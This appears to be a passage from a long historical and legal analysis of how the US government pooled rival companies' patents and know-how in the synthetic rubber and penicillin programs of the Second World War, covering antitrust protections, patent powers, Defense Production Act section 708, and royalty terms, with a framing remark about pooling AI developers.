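# Wartime government pooling of rival industrial research programs

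## Why governments asked rivals to share: the emergencies of 1939 to 1943

In a government-brokered pool, a government persuades or compels rival firms to share their patents, manufacturing know-how or research results. The United States set up the fullest examples during the Second World War, in synthetic rubber and penicillin. These examples bear on whether a government today should bring competing developers of artificial intelligence into one effort, and what it would gain or lose by doing so.

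### Patents and know-how

An inventor who takes out a patent publishes a description of the invention, and for a term of years the patent's owner may stop anyone else from using it without a license. Two companies that each own patents the other needs can sign a cross-license, which lets each use the other's patents. Know-how is unpatented practical knowledge of how to make something work, such as how hot to run a reactor or how long to mill a batch. Firms usually keep it secret.

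Sharing patent licenses without know-how, or know-how without licenses, may achieve very little. A license to make butadiene, the main ingredient of the wartime synthetic rubber, allowed a company to build a plant but did not show it how. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, counted over 600 engineering drawings for one such plant. President Roosevelt had asked the three men, the heads of Harvard and MIT and the financier Bernard Baruch, to investigate the rubber crisis. A company that had the know-how but no license could face patent claims. The tire makers Goodyear and Goodrich had each developed a synthetic rubber before the war. Standard Oil of New Jersey, a forerunner of ExxonMobil, regarded both products as versions of a rubber on which it held the patents, and it served the two companies with notices of infringement even in 1941, during the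 emergency. This account comes from *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a critical history that the economist Robert Solo wrote for a Senate subcommittee on patents.

### The rubber cutoff

The United States grew almost no rubber. It bought its supply from Southeast Asia and used about 70 percent of it for tires. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon held nearly all the plantations. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, estimates that the country lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply, while Roosevelt's committee put the loss at 90 percent. Americans had used 781,259 long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) in 1941. The stockpile peaked at 634,152 long tons in April 1942, less than ten months' supply at that rate. A year's supply from Africa and Latin America, the remaining sellers, would have lasted about two weeks.

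In September 1942 Conant and colleagues estimated that the United States had, or could import by the end of 1943, some 631,000 tons of rubber. The armed forces, the allies and other essential users would need 842,000 tons in the same period, even with nothing set aside for the tires of private cars. Synthetic rubber had to fill the gap of 211,000 tons, and the committee thought an industry of that size would normally take a dozen years to build. Field argues that the shortage helped to rule out an invasion of France in 1943. He estimates that an invasion would have left the Allies about 83,000 tons short even after they emptied the American stockpile. The estimate is rough because he counts the whole rise in American consumption between 1943 and 1944 as rubber needed for an invasion. He also lists a lack of landing craft as an obstacle.

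The committee wrote that few people had expected such a loss at the time of Pearl Harbor. Field disputes this with good evidence. Dwight Eisenhower, then an Army major, had warned of a cutoff in an official report in 1930, and by early 1939 the Army and Navy Munitions Board was discussing synthetic rubber with Standard Oil. Field puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, the Houston businessman who oversaw the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's lending agency. According to the Library of Congress's *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, the country had only 125,800 tons in stock at the end of 1939, and the RFC formed a subsidiary, the Rubber Reserve Company, to buy more after a change in the law in June 1940. Jones limited what Rubber Reserve would pay because he thought that if he bid the price up, growers would hold back their rubber and wait for it to rise further.

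Field calculates that another $600 million, at the prewar price of 20 cents a pound, would have bought as much rubber as the synthetic plants produced in the whole war. Storage would have raised the total to $780 million, against about $2.16 billion to build the plants and run them for two years. This assumes that the government could have bought an extra 1.34 million long tons, well over a year's consumption, without moving the price much, and it leaves out the value of the industry that the country had afterwards. But the gap is wide. Washington came to need a crash program, and with it the cooperation of rival companies, partly because it had put off buying a cheaper stockpile.

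### How the rubbers are made

Natural rubber consists of very long chains of isoprene, a small molecule with five carbon atoms. Chemists had no economical way to make isoprene in bulk, so they turned to butadiene, a close relative with four carbon atoms. GR-S, the American program's general-purpose rubber, consists of about three parts butadiene to one part styrene, polymerized (linked into chains) together. The Germans, who developed it, called it Buna S. A car tire with a GR-S tread lasted about 90 percent as long as one of natural rubber. But makers of heavy truck tires still had to blend in natural rubber, and factories took about a third longer to work the synthetic material.

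Styrene was already a commercial product, so the difficulty was butadiene. Butane, butylene and butadiene each have four carbon atoms, with ten, eight and six hydrogen atoms respectively, so a refiner can make butadiene by stripping hydrogen from either of the other two over a catalyst at high temperature. A chemist can also make it from alcohol by joining two-carbon molecules in pairs and removing water and hydrogen. Field names isobutylene as the source in Standard's preferred process, but the committee's appendix on chemistry rules this out because isobutylene, which has the same atoms as butylene in a different arrangement, does not convert to butadiene.

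Making GR-S therefore required separate plants to produce butadiene, produce styrene and polymerize the two. Tire makers then had to compound the rubber (mix in other ingredients), mill it, build the tire and vulcanize it (heat it with sulfur so that the chains lock together). Oil companies knew about making butadiene, chemical companies about making styrene, and tire companies about most of the rest.

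Standard invented butyl itself. In 1937 two of its chemists, R. M. Thomas and W. J. Sparks, found that polymerizing isobutylene with a little butadiene gave a stable, rubbery material. Butyl holds air extremely well, but it made poor tires. In the tests that Conant and colleagues collected, butyl tires ran 40 to 50 percent as far as natural rubber tires, and about two-thirds of the first batch failed. Refiners also wanted isobutylene for aviation gasoline.

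### How Standard Oil came to hold German rubber patents

Standard Oil's involvement in rubber grew out of its interest in gasoline. In the 1920s the German chemical combine IG Farben was ready to produce motor fuel from low-grade coal. Standard thought the German methods might yield more gasoline from crude oil and would provide a second source of fuel if new oil discoveries fell behind demand. Under agreements of 1927 and 1929, as Solo describes them, Standard gave IG 546,011 of its own shares, worth about $65 million, and obtained control of the process outside Germany. The companies also agreed that IG would keep to chemicals and Standard to oil, except in Germany, where IG would make oil products from coal.

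A further agreement in 1930, which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal later examined, created a jointly owned company called Jasco to develop new processes for making chemicals from oil. Whichever parent company originated a process took a five-eighths share in it, and the other took three-eighths. The agreement did not cover IG's older method of making butadiene from coal and limestone. IG then worked out how to make butadiene from oil and gas, which brought the work under Jasco and gave Standard a minority share in the Buna rubbers.

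Standard was much more successful at getting the patents than the know-how. By October 1938 German officials required IG to obtain consent before it passed fundamental new knowledge about Buna abroad, according to trial records in the Mazal Library. When war broke out in September 1939, Frank Howard, who directed Standard's research and patent agreements, met an IG executive named Ringer at The Hague to dissolve the partnership. In Solo's account, Standard took the joint patents for the United States and the British and French empires, and IG took them for the rest of the world. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Markham* (1945), a federal court found that Ringer had brought signed assignments for other patents but none for Buna. The judge also concluded that the two men had not meant the territorial split of the Jasco patents to bind anyone. The Nuremberg judges cited American rulings that the Hague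 transfers were a sham, according to a passage in the Mazal Library. That finding mattered because Washington had by then seized German patents.

In 1940 IG refused to tell Standard anything about the units in which it polymerized Buna, although Standard was disclosing all its own butyl research. So Standard, which had the strongest legal claim to GR-S in America, had never received working instructions from the people who made it. Standard also held a German process for making butadiene from alcohol, but when it offered the process to the Secretary of Agriculture in May 1942, its president admitted that the company had no commercial experience with it.

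### From a private plan to government plants

Standard, which owned the strongest patents, first tried to organize the sharing itself, on terms that left it in charge. In January 1940 it proposed a jointly owned synthetic rubber company in which it would hold 51 percent of the common stock and tire makers could buy into the rest. Three months later it dropped the plan, ostensibly for fear of an antitrust suit. It then proposed a cross-licensing scheme that would have sent most of the royalties to Standard, but that also failed.

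After Germany overran France, the rubber committee of a new mobilization body, the National Defense Advisory Commission, asked the companies how much capacity they would like to build, added up the answers and recommended about 100,000 tons a year. Solo is scathing about the method but concedes that nobody outside the companies was showing any initiative. Jones cut the figure to 40,000 tons. Early in 1941 he let even that program lapse, while his deputy assured Standard that the rubber in sight would last three years. Jones then offered four very small polymerization plants, with no butadiene plants to supply them.

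In May 1941 William Knudsen, head of the Office of Production Management, pressed Jones to go ahead with 40,000 tons. In September the RFC ordered Standard to stop engineering work on a butadiene plant at Baton Rouge, but Standard continued at its own expense, according to the timeline in an earlier draft of Field (2025), *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*. At the time of Pearl Harbor, nobody had begun building a butadiene plant. In Jones's partial defense, officials could reasonably put the country's civilian needs anywhere between 500,000 and a million tons a year, and Solo doubts that anyone could have shown at the time that 100,000 tons was a wiser figure than 40,000.

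The contract terms settled in May 1941 lasted through the war. The government, through an RFC subsidiary called the Defense Plant Corporation, would pay for the plants and own them. Private companies would build and run them on cost-plus-fee terms, with the government repaying their costs and adding a fee as profit. An earlier version had asked the companies for a quarter of the money and guaranteed them against operating losses. Government ownership removed the risk that a firm would invest its own capital in a plant and then see cheap natural rubber return. It also weakened the firm's reason to economize. Solo made the same objection to the earlier version, arguing that the guarantee left the companies' engineers with no need to consider commercial criteria when they chose a process.

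Seven companies attended that meeting: Standard Oil, the "Big Four" tire makers (Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and United States Rubber) and two chemical firms, Du Pont and Union Carbide. The tire makers would polymerize the rubber. Union Carbide took on making butadiene from alcohol, and oil companies took on making it from petroleum. Koppers and Dow Chemical later joined the styrene program. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct wartime industry, and that month officials announced a target of 400,000 tons of rubber a year. By September the committee was asking for 845,000 tons.

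Washington could supply money and priorities for steel, but it had very few engineers of its own. Conant and colleagues found that the agencies relied on one part-time technical adviser and on committees drawn from the industry, so the knowledge had to come from the companies, and it moved slowly. In July 1942 Rubber Reserve signed an agreement with the four big tire makers under which it alone could pass their information on compounding GR-S to other firms. The War Production Board's rubber branch, which wanted to teach the whole industry, then spent six weeks getting that information released. Conant and colleagues asked for complete interchange of information and as much competition in research as possible, citing laboratory science as a field that has both. But they acknowledged that the rubber companies expected to fight one another for a large new market after the war, an expectation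 university scientists did not have.

### Penicillin: a drug without a factory

The difficulty with penicillin was making enough of it, not finding a substitute for something else. Alexander Fleming had noticed in London in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, and in 1940 Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford showed that an extract of it saved infected mice. Early in 1941 they treated a policeman who was dying of an infection. He improved for several days, but the mold yielded so little of the drug that the team ran out, even after recovering some from his urine, and he died. That summer Florey took the problem to the United States.

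Armies had an obvious interest in medical research. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) cites a historian's finding that disease had killed more servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier American war. Roosevelt had just created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and its Committee on Medical Research was responsible for medicine. OSRD contracted with universities and companies instead of doing the research itself, on terms meant to leave the contractor with neither gain nor loss. It spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, about 570 of them medical.

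Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and the other drug companies that took up penicillin competed with one another, as the tire makers did. But no company controlled penicillin through patents as Standard controlled Buna, and none yet knew how to make the drug on an industrial scale, so at first they had few production secrets to protect.

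## The legal powers: antitrust protection, patent seizure and the threat of compulsion

Companies that pooled their research in 1941 ran a legal risk even when the federal government had asked them to. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime for businesses to combine or conspire in restraint of trade. A later statute lets anyone whose business is injured by such a combination sue for three times the damage. Neither law makes an exception for cooperation that a government official has encouraged.

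### Why sharing research can break antitrust law

Exchanging research is legal in itself, but it can help rivals restrict competition. Rivals who show each other their technical plans learn what each intends to make, and they can easily go on to agree how much to produce or what to charge. Companies that pool their patents can refuse licenses to everyone else. Standard Oil and IG Farben had exchanged research under agreements that also kept each company out of the other's field, and antitrust law forbids that kind of division.

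Fowler Hamilton argued in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* (1942) that such bargains had held back war production. He ran the national defense section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had by then brought cases over aluminum, magnesium, military optical instruments, machine tools, drugs and synthetic rubber. Many of these were still only charges, and Hamilton was defending his own office's work, but his reasoning did not depend on any one case. Fifty-six corporations held about three-quarters of the value of defense contracts, and their managers feared that new wartime capacity would spoil their markets after the war. He quoted a 1940 complaint in *The Economist* that Britain had recruited its industrial controllers from trade associations accustomed to restricting output, and that tank and aircraft production had suffered. On this view, a government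 that organizes cooperation among rivals may lend its authority to a cartel.

Officials who wanted more production worried that fear of prosecution would stop useful cooperation. Time magazine reported in 1941 that many manufacturers who tried to follow the Office of Production Management's lead were nervous about Thurman Arnold, the head of the Antitrust Division. Standard had said it dropped the jointly owned rubber company it proposed in 1940 because it feared an antitrust suit.

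### Clearance by letter

Attorney General Robert Jackson promised not to prosecute companies for what they did in good faith at a government agency's request, provided the agency followed a set procedure. He described the procedure on April 29, 1941, in identical letters to the Office of Production Management and the government's price-control agency. An agency could call an industry committee together to collect information and give advice, but the committee could not set industry policy or press any company to comply. If the agency wanted companies to act, it first had to clear the general plan with the Justice Department, then put each specific request in writing with its general counsel's approval.

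Agencies used the procedure widely. Hamilton lists arrangements to save cork and tin, to make more titanium pigment, and to have aircraft manufacturers cross-license certain patents. In October 1941 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, extended the procedure to small manufacturers who wanted to combine their facilities and bid for defense contracts together.

The protection was weak, however. Attorney General Jackson kept the right to seek a court order against any arrangement he found contrary to the public interest if the companies continued it after a warning. His promise covered only the Justice Department, so a competitor that thought a pool had shut it out could still sue for triple damages.

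In a second concession, on March 20, 1942, the Attorney General, Arnold and the Secretaries of War and the Navy agreed that either Secretary could have an antitrust investigation or suit postponed if he thought it would seriously interfere with the war effort. The Attorney General could appeal to the President. Roosevelt accepted the policy but insisted that nobody should use the war to escape a penalty, and the officials promised to ask Congress for more time to bring the postponed cases. The policy did not cover fraud against the government.

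### The certificate procedure of June 1942

The U.S. Congress (1942) went further on June 11, 1942. The Small Business Mobilization Act deals mostly with loans and contracts for small firms, but its section 12 gave the chairman of the War Production Board the power to protect companies from antitrust law. The procedure had four parts:

1. The chairman consulted the Attorney General. He did not need the Attorney General's consent.
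2. He asked one or more companies in writing to do something, or to refrain from doing it. If the companies had come up with the plan themselves, he could approve it in writing instead.
3. He found that the action was "requisite to the prosecution of the war" and certified this in writing to the Attorney General.
4. The Attorney General published the certificate in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette. He published the details of the plan only if he thought that doing so served the public interest, and he reported to Congress on the use of the section at least every 120 days.

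Once the chairman had issued a certificate, nobody could begin a prosecution or a civil action over the certified conduct under the antitrust laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act. This closed the gap in Jackson's letter by barring private suits as well as government ones. But a certificate did not protect a company from an infringement claim if it used a rival's invention without a license, so a pool needed licenses too.

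The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but the withdrawal applied only to later conduct. Section 12 was to lapse six months after the end of the war, or sooner if Congress or the President chose. Companies would keep their protection for anything they had done while it was in force, so they could share information during the war without fearing prosecution for it afterward. Congress repealed the section on July 25, 1947, according to the U.S. Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012).

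Section 12 also gave the decision to the official responsible for war production. Under Jackson's letter, the Justice Department had to approve the general plan, but now the Attorney General could only advise, publish and report. The change made it easier to dismiss Hamilton's worry about cartels with official backing. It also meant that companies had to satisfy only one agency, the one that wanted their cooperation.

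### When were the penicillin companies safe?

The penicillin program shows how uncertain antitrust protection could be. Drug companies had some reason to be cautious, because in December 1941 the Justice Department had charged Ciba, Schering and Roche-Organon in cases that Hamilton lists among the department's attacks on restricted production. In 1943 the government asked a group of competing manufacturers to share research on making penicillin by chemical synthesis.

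On December 7, 1943, Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, signed the "Proposal for Collaboration between Certain Companies and the Government". *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann 1983) describes two conflicting accounts of its legal effect. A 1958 Federal Trade Commission report holds that Nelson's signature removed any possibility of an antitrust prosecution, while a 1980 history by W. H. Helfand and coauthors holds that the companies were not fully free of liability until June 21, 1944. Swann supposes that the Commission took Nelson's signature to mean that his board would answer for any prosecution that followed.

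That reasoning fits section 12 poorly. A signature on a proposal could serve as the chairman's written approval, but the section also required him to certify in writing to the Attorney General that the collaboration was necessary to the war, and it did not let the board assume a company's liability. The later date would make sense if the Attorney General received the certificate only in June 1944. Even then, a lawyer could have argued that the certificate covered the collaboration from December, since the section protected any act that complied with the chairman's approval while the law was in force.

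By either date, at least a year and a half had passed since Congress created the procedure. Helfand and his coauthors add that antitrust law never really threatened the penicillin projects, and if they are right, the delay did little harm. The companies went ahead with the research before they had antitrust protection that every historian accepts as complete. They may have assumed that they were unlikely to be prosecuted for making a drug the government clearly wanted.

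### Powers over patents

Antitrust protection helped only companies that were willing to share. If a company refused, the government had several powers over patents, most of which it could use without the owner's agreement.

The oldest of these powers came from a 1910 statute, which Congress strengthened in 1918. If the government or one of its contractors used a patented invention without a license, the owner could not stop the work or sue the contractor, and could only sue the United States for reasonable compensation. In effect, the government could use any patent at once and argue about the price later. But the law did not cover a company's sales to private customers, so a tire maker or chemical firm with plans for the postwar market still wanted a license.

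Enemy-owned patents were even easier to obtain. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 had created an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy property in the United States. During the First World War the Custodian seized several thousand German chemical patents and sold them to the new Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American firms. Congress widened the seizure power on December 18, 1941, and Roosevelt set up a new Custodian's office in March 1942. This time the Custodian kept the patents and licensed them to American companies. His office also seized patents that Standard claimed to have bought from IG in 1939, and Standard sued to get them back. Its claim to the Buna patents was weak because it had received no signed assignment for them at The Hague.

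The Royalty Adjustment Act of October 31, 1942 let the government reduce the royalties its suppliers paid under existing licenses, which it bore as part of the cost of the goods. If the head of a war agency thought the royalties excessive, he could notify the supplier and the patent owner and set a lower rate, or none. The supplier then could not pay more than the new rate, and the patent owner could sue the government for the difference. The act also covered unpatented inventions, but only if the owner had already licensed them.

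None of these powers gave the government access to know-how. It could use a patent without permission because the patent already described the invention, but it could use what an engineer had learned about running a reactor only if the engineer explained it. Standard had faced the same problem when it obtained IG's Buna patents but never IG's working instructions.

Wartime agencies could also issue direct orders. Hamilton notes that a company obeying an order under a statute was not at risk under antitrust law, and that by early 1942 growing shortages were leading the agencies to rely more on formal orders and less on informal arrangements. Orders work well for something an inspector can check, such as whether a factory has stopped using tin, but it is much harder to check whether a company has told its rivals everything useful it knows. Hamilton thought informal arrangements were better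 where officials had no statutory power or had to adapt to changing conditions, and research is a good example of the second case.

### The case against Standard Oil

On March 25, 1942, the Justice Department filed criminal charges and a civil complaint against Standard, along with a consent decree, which is a court order whose terms the two sides have settled without a trial. Standard and the other defendants did not contest the criminal charges and paid fines totaling $50,000, a trivial sum for a company of Standard's size. More importantly, the decree required Standard to license its synthetic rubber patents without royalties during the war.

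Five days earlier, the President had accepted a policy of postponing antitrust cases, but it did not protect Standard from this one. Arnold argued in public that Standard's agreement with IG had delayed synthetic rubber in the United States. Standard denied it. The case ended in a consent decree without a trial, so no court determined whether Arnold was right.

### How voluntary was the sharing?

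The companies may have shared their rubber patents because the government had a case ready against the most important owner. Time, in a report on Jesse Jones's testimony to Congress, said that the American owners had pooled their synthetic rubber patents in Rubber Reserve on December 19, 1941, and gave much of the credit to "nudges from the Department of Justice". If the companies were responding to that case, they pooled their patents before the department had to bring it.

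The owners signed three months before the consent decree and before Roosevelt set up the new Custodian's office. Section 12 and the Royalty Adjustment Act came later still, so none of these measures could have directly compelled the owners to sign. The companies perhaps anticipated some of them, since Congress had widened the seizure power only the day before they signed. But Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor twelve days earlier, and the government was offering to pay for the plants. Either would have given a rubber company reason to sign without pressure from Arnold.

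Standard's conduct before the war is the most useful evidence here. In 1940, when no one was compelling it, the company twice offered to share its rubber patents on terms that favored itself. It was already willing to share, but by 1942 the terms had changed, probably in large part because of the threat of prosecution.

Legal pressure was much less effective at getting companies to share know-how. The rubber branch still waited six weeks for the tire makers' compounding information after the owners had pooled their patents and Standard had accepted the decree.

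The government needed to put less pressure on penicillin manufacturers. No company had a commanding patent to seize, and the manufacturers helped write their own terms. Swann notes that provisions in the government's research contracts closely resembled those the drug companies had suggested. These firms had bargaining power because the government wanted their chemists' work more than any patent they held.

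### Voluntary agreements since 1950

Congress returned to the idea in the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed for the Korean War. Section 708 lets competing companies make government-approved "voluntary agreements" and gives them some protection from antitrust law. Congress rewrote the section in 1975 and revised it heavily in 1991. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, sets far stricter requirements than the wartime law did.

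The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it. He can then delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official. This official must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching any company, and must also have the Attorney General's approval. The official's agency must issue rules on how it will develop and run such agreements.

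The companies then work out the agreement at meetings chaired by the official. The Attorney General and the chairman of the Commission, or their delegates, also attend. The government must announce each meeting seven days ahead and keep a word-for-word transcript. It can close a meeting to the public to protect information such as classified material and trade secrets, but this does not keep a company's secrets from the rivals attending. The Attorney General and the Commission still receive the full transcript of a closed meeting.

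Before an agreement takes effect, the official must also certify in writing that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. This gives the Attorney General the veto that section 12 took away in 1942. The same steps apply to each "plan of action", a document that sets out how the companies will carry out the agreement. Agreements and plans expire after five years unless the two officials renew them, and either official can end or change them at any time.

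Even then, the companies get less protection than the wartime law gave them. Section 12 stopped anyone from bringing a case, while Section 708 only gives a company a defense to raise once a case has been brought. The company must prove that it kept to the terms of an approved agreement and followed the rules, and that the government actively supervised the arrangement. It loses the defense if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. A second defense protects a company that has to break a contract in an emergency to carry out the agreement, though it must still limit the damage as far as it can.

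Section 708 does not empower the government to make a company join an agreement or to take its patents or know-how. It might still cover a research pool. Until 2009 the text tied these agreements to preparedness programs and to expanding production beyond civilian needs. Congress then replaced that wording with a simple requirement that an agreement help provide for the national defense.

Recent agreements have dealt with supplies rather than research. President Trump delegated the power for COVID-19 on March 27, 2020, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies was published on August 17 in the Federal Register as *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). A plan of action for masks, gowns and other protective equipment followed in December, more than eight months after the delegation, which is a long time in an emergency. The Federal Emergency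 Management Agency (FEMA), which ran the agreement, announced four more plans in May 2021, including one for diagnostic tests (FEMA, 2021). An agency could presumably move faster a second time, with its rules already written. But we can learn little from the pandemic agreement about how section 708 would work for rivals asked to share research, because its purpose was to share the information needed to get equipment and medical supplies to people quickly, according to FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021).

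The government has since used section 708 in other industries. A 2025 executive order directed the Secretary of Energy to seek agreements with nuclear companies, and in April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) approved a nuclear fuel consortium's revised agreement and plans. The department called the companies' protection a "limited antitrust defense". On June 11, 2026, the President delegated the section 708 power for munitions to the Secretary of War, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains (Federal Register, 2026).

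Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress let those parts lapse in October and November 2025. A stopgap law signed in September 2026 moved their expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Section 708, which lets the President approve cooperation among rivals, is one of the few permanent parts (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). If the temporary parts lapsed again, the President would keep that power but lose the powers to make companies put defense orders first and to help pay for new plants.

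## What the rubber agreements made companies share, and how they were paid

The government owned the synthetic rubber plants, but private companies designed and ran them, using processes that they or their rivals had patented. Rubber Reserve therefore had to settle what it would pay for the patents and how one company would learn a process another had developed. Nobody could list in advance which inventions the plants would need. Some of the most useful know-how, such as recipes for compounding rubber, might also be worth a lot to its owners after the war.

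### Why Rubber Reserve chose a fixed royalty

The government could have seized the patents and left their owners to seek compensation in court. The companies would have resisted this strongly, according to Solo, whose Senate study summarizes the agreements one by one. The government could also have made the companies pool their patents at once and had arbitrators set the royalties later, when each invention's worth was clear from its use in the plants. This would have tied payment to results, but until the arbitrators ruled, neither the companies nor the government would have known how much the government owed.

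Rubber Reserve decided to negotiate a royalty in advance, usually a flat payment covering every invention, past or future, that the companies might build into the government's plants. It let the companies divide the money and, for the most part, arrange their own exchanges of information, stepping in only occasionally to mediate. Rubber Reserve wanted to limit its bill and to get rights to any research it paid for. It also hoped to sell the plants after the war, and a buyer would need the patents and know-how to run them.

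Solo regards this as the simple way out for an agency that could bargain over royalties but could not judge a process. He is partly right, but he passes over a good reason to negotiate, since a company whose patents had just been seized would have had little incentive to share its know-how. He does accept that the fixed royalty let the government know what it would owe, gave companies less reason to fear patent suits, and let a new operator take over a complicated plant without first bargaining with every patent owner.

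In some agreements, the companies licensed their inventions to Rubber Reserve, which could pass the licenses on to the firms running its plants. These licenses covered only inventions made before a cutoff date, but a company could go on using those inventions long after it. In other agreements, the companies licensed their inventions to one another, and Rubber Reserve got a promise that newcomers could have licenses too.

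### GR-S: free licenses in return for free licenses

Standard Oil and the Big Four tire makers made the first agreement, which Time dated to December 19, 1941. It provided royalty-free licenses for Buna S, or GR-S, and set up a committee through which the five companies exchanged technical information. Rubber Reserve could pass that information to other companies working for it, as long as they shared theirs in return. Time reported that all the American patent owners had joined the pool, but Solo lists only these five companies as parties.

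Rubber Reserve then signed direct agreements with many more companies. Each company licensed its own patents on making general-purpose Buna rubber, and in return it could use, without royalties, all the Buna patents that Rubber Reserve held or had the right to license. It also had to contribute its technical information under a uniform system of collection and exchange. Companies that joined later also received what earlier members had contributed.

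This arrangement spared everyone the work of pricing individual patents. It was also generous to companies that had little to contribute, since they received the same license as those with a great deal. The tire makers may have tolerated this because they needed rubber, and their patents could not have earned much without it in 1942.

Standard still disputed the Alien Property Custodian's claim to the main Buna patents, but in 1943 it gave Rubber Reserve a free license for the life of the patents. Rubber Reserve could then grant permanent free licenses to any company that helped the war program and licensed its own patents on similar terms. Rubber Reserve now had permission from both possible owners, so the program no longer depended on who won the dispute. The license went further than Standard's consent decree, which had made the company's rubber patents free only during the war.

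On July 3, 1942, the Big Four signed a separate agreement on compounding. Each company licensed its compounding patents to Rubber Reserve, which licensed them to the other three, again without royalty. A technical committee handled the exchange of information and advised Rubber Reserve on it. Its members came from the same four companies, according to a federal judge's opinion in a patent suit that grew out of the program, *General Tire & Rubber Co. v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (Battisti, 1972).

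Knowing how to compound rubber was worth more to a tire maker than most patents, because it largely determined the quality of the tire. Rubber Reserve, not the four companies, was responsible for the six-week delay in releasing this knowledge to their competitors. Conant and colleagues reported on September 10 that full information had reached all the rubber companies only in the previous few days, more than two months after the signing.

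### Styrene and butadiene: an eighth of a cent to divide

Companies had several rival ways of making butadiene, and none wanted to give its process away. The agreements for butadiene and styrene, the two ingredients of GR-S, therefore carried a royalty. Oil and chemical companies signed the styrene agreement on March 4, 1942, and another group signed the general butadiene agreement on September 5. Neither agreement gave Rubber Reserve its own license. The companies promised to share patents and information with one another, and to license new operators of government plants on reasonable terms.

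Rubber Reserve repaid each producer's costs and added a fee of one-eighth of a cent for every pound of butadiene or styrene. The fee was a ceiling meant to cover every patent claim on that pound. The producer received it first, but if it had used another company's patented process, that company could claim a share, possibly all of it if the producer had used no other process. The technical adviser, an outside expert who also handled requests for information, tried to settle these claims. If he failed, the case went to an arbitrator both sides accepted. If they could not agree on one, the senior judge of the District of Columbia's appeals court picked the arbitrator. A settlement applied only while the agreement lasted, and both agreements ran until the end of the national emergency.

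Solo could not tell whether Rubber Reserve got a good bargain, because neither the agency nor the companies ever explained how they decided what royalty was reasonable. We cannot say what the patents would have earned in an open market, but the royalties were a very small part of the program's cost. Since GR-S consists almost entirely of butadiene and styrene, the two royalties together came to about an eighth of a cent per pound of rubber, less than 1 percent of the prewar price of natural rubber. If the plants had made the 845,000 long tons a year that Conant and colleagues wanted, Rubber Reserve would have paid about $2.4 million a year in these royalties, for an industry that cost more than $600 million to build.

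The companies with the main petroleum processes also made a narrower agreement among themselves, covering the catalytic removal of hydrogen and other methods. They were Standard, Shell, Phillips Petroleum, Universal Oil Products and two engineering firms, M. W. Kellogg and Lummus. These companies licensed one another without royalty and exchanged information with their licensees without going through the technical adviser. Four of the six, counting Shell's parent company, had joined with IG Farben and others in August 1939 in an oil-refining patent pool called Catalytic Research Associates.

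While the general agreement lasted, new licensees owed one-eighth of a cent for each pound of butadiene they made for Rubber Reserve. Rubber Reserve paid them the same amount for patents, so a newcomer using the group's process passed on its entire royalty. The rate rose to three-sixteenths of a cent once the general agreement ended. For butadiene that a licensee used itself or sold to anyone else, the rate was three-eighths of a cent, or $375,000 a year for a plant making 100 million pounds.

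Companies that entered styrene production later faced similar terms. They owed an eighth of a cent per pound on styrene made for Rubber Reserve during the war, and a percentage of the cost or price on styrene made for it afterward. They owed 5 percent of the sale price on styrene made for any other purpose. These rates were too low to keep a determined company out, but they gave the companies that had signed first an advantage over newcomers, which would grow if the plants became privately owned.

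### Butyl and the postwar bill

Standard's agreement on butyl shows what the company asked for when it owned both the patents and the know-how. It licensed Rubber Reserve and the firms working for it under every butyl invention Standard made up to six months after the fighting ended. The licenses were free during the war. Afterward, licensees would owe 5 percent of net sales until total production reached 100,000 long tons, 4 percent until 200,000, and 3 percent from then on. The total included butyl that Standard and its licensees had already made, so wartime production would count toward the lower rates.

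At the prewar natural rubber price of 20 cents a pound, a 5 percent royalty would be one cent a pound, eight times the rate on butadiene. Standard also charged for its technical information, which a licensee could have only "upon payment of reasonable compensation". Standard was much less generous with butyl, which it had invented and knew how to make, than with Buna S.

Rubber Reserve signed other special agreements with Du Pont for neoprene and with the Thiokol Corporation for a material used in retreading tires. It also agreed to pay royalties to Goodyear, United States Rubber and Du Pont for particular patents or materials. Neoprene and Thiokol had specialized uses, but they mattered much less than GR-S to the program's later history.

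The agreements were vague about what a private buyer of a government plant would pay for patents after the war. Solo found the promises of "reasonable" terms almost worthless as guarantees. He excuses the officials for this because of the rush in 1942, but not for leaving the matter unsettled later. In August 1942 Jesse Jones told Conant's committee that an unclear contract was not dangerous, because companies would correct it if asked and "nobody is going to buck the Government". That was reasonable to believe during the war, when the government was the companies' only customer, but much less reasonable once they were bidding for the plants.

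### What an operator gained from a rival's better process

Solo's most serious objection to the royalty is that it gave a plant's operator a reason to avoid its competitors' best ideas. If a plant made 100 million pounds of butadiene a year by its operator's own patented process, Rubber Reserve would repay the operator's costs and add an eighth of a cent per pound, or $125,000 a year, for patents. The operator would keep the full $125,000 because no other company had a claim on it.

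Suppose a rival has a patented process that would save one cent a pound. If the operator adopts it, the plant's costs fall by $1 million a year. The government pays those costs, so it keeps the whole saving and the operator gains nothing. The rival can also claim a share of the royalty, up to the full $125,000. An operator that cared only about money would therefore not adopt the process, and the government would forgo the saving of $1 million a year.

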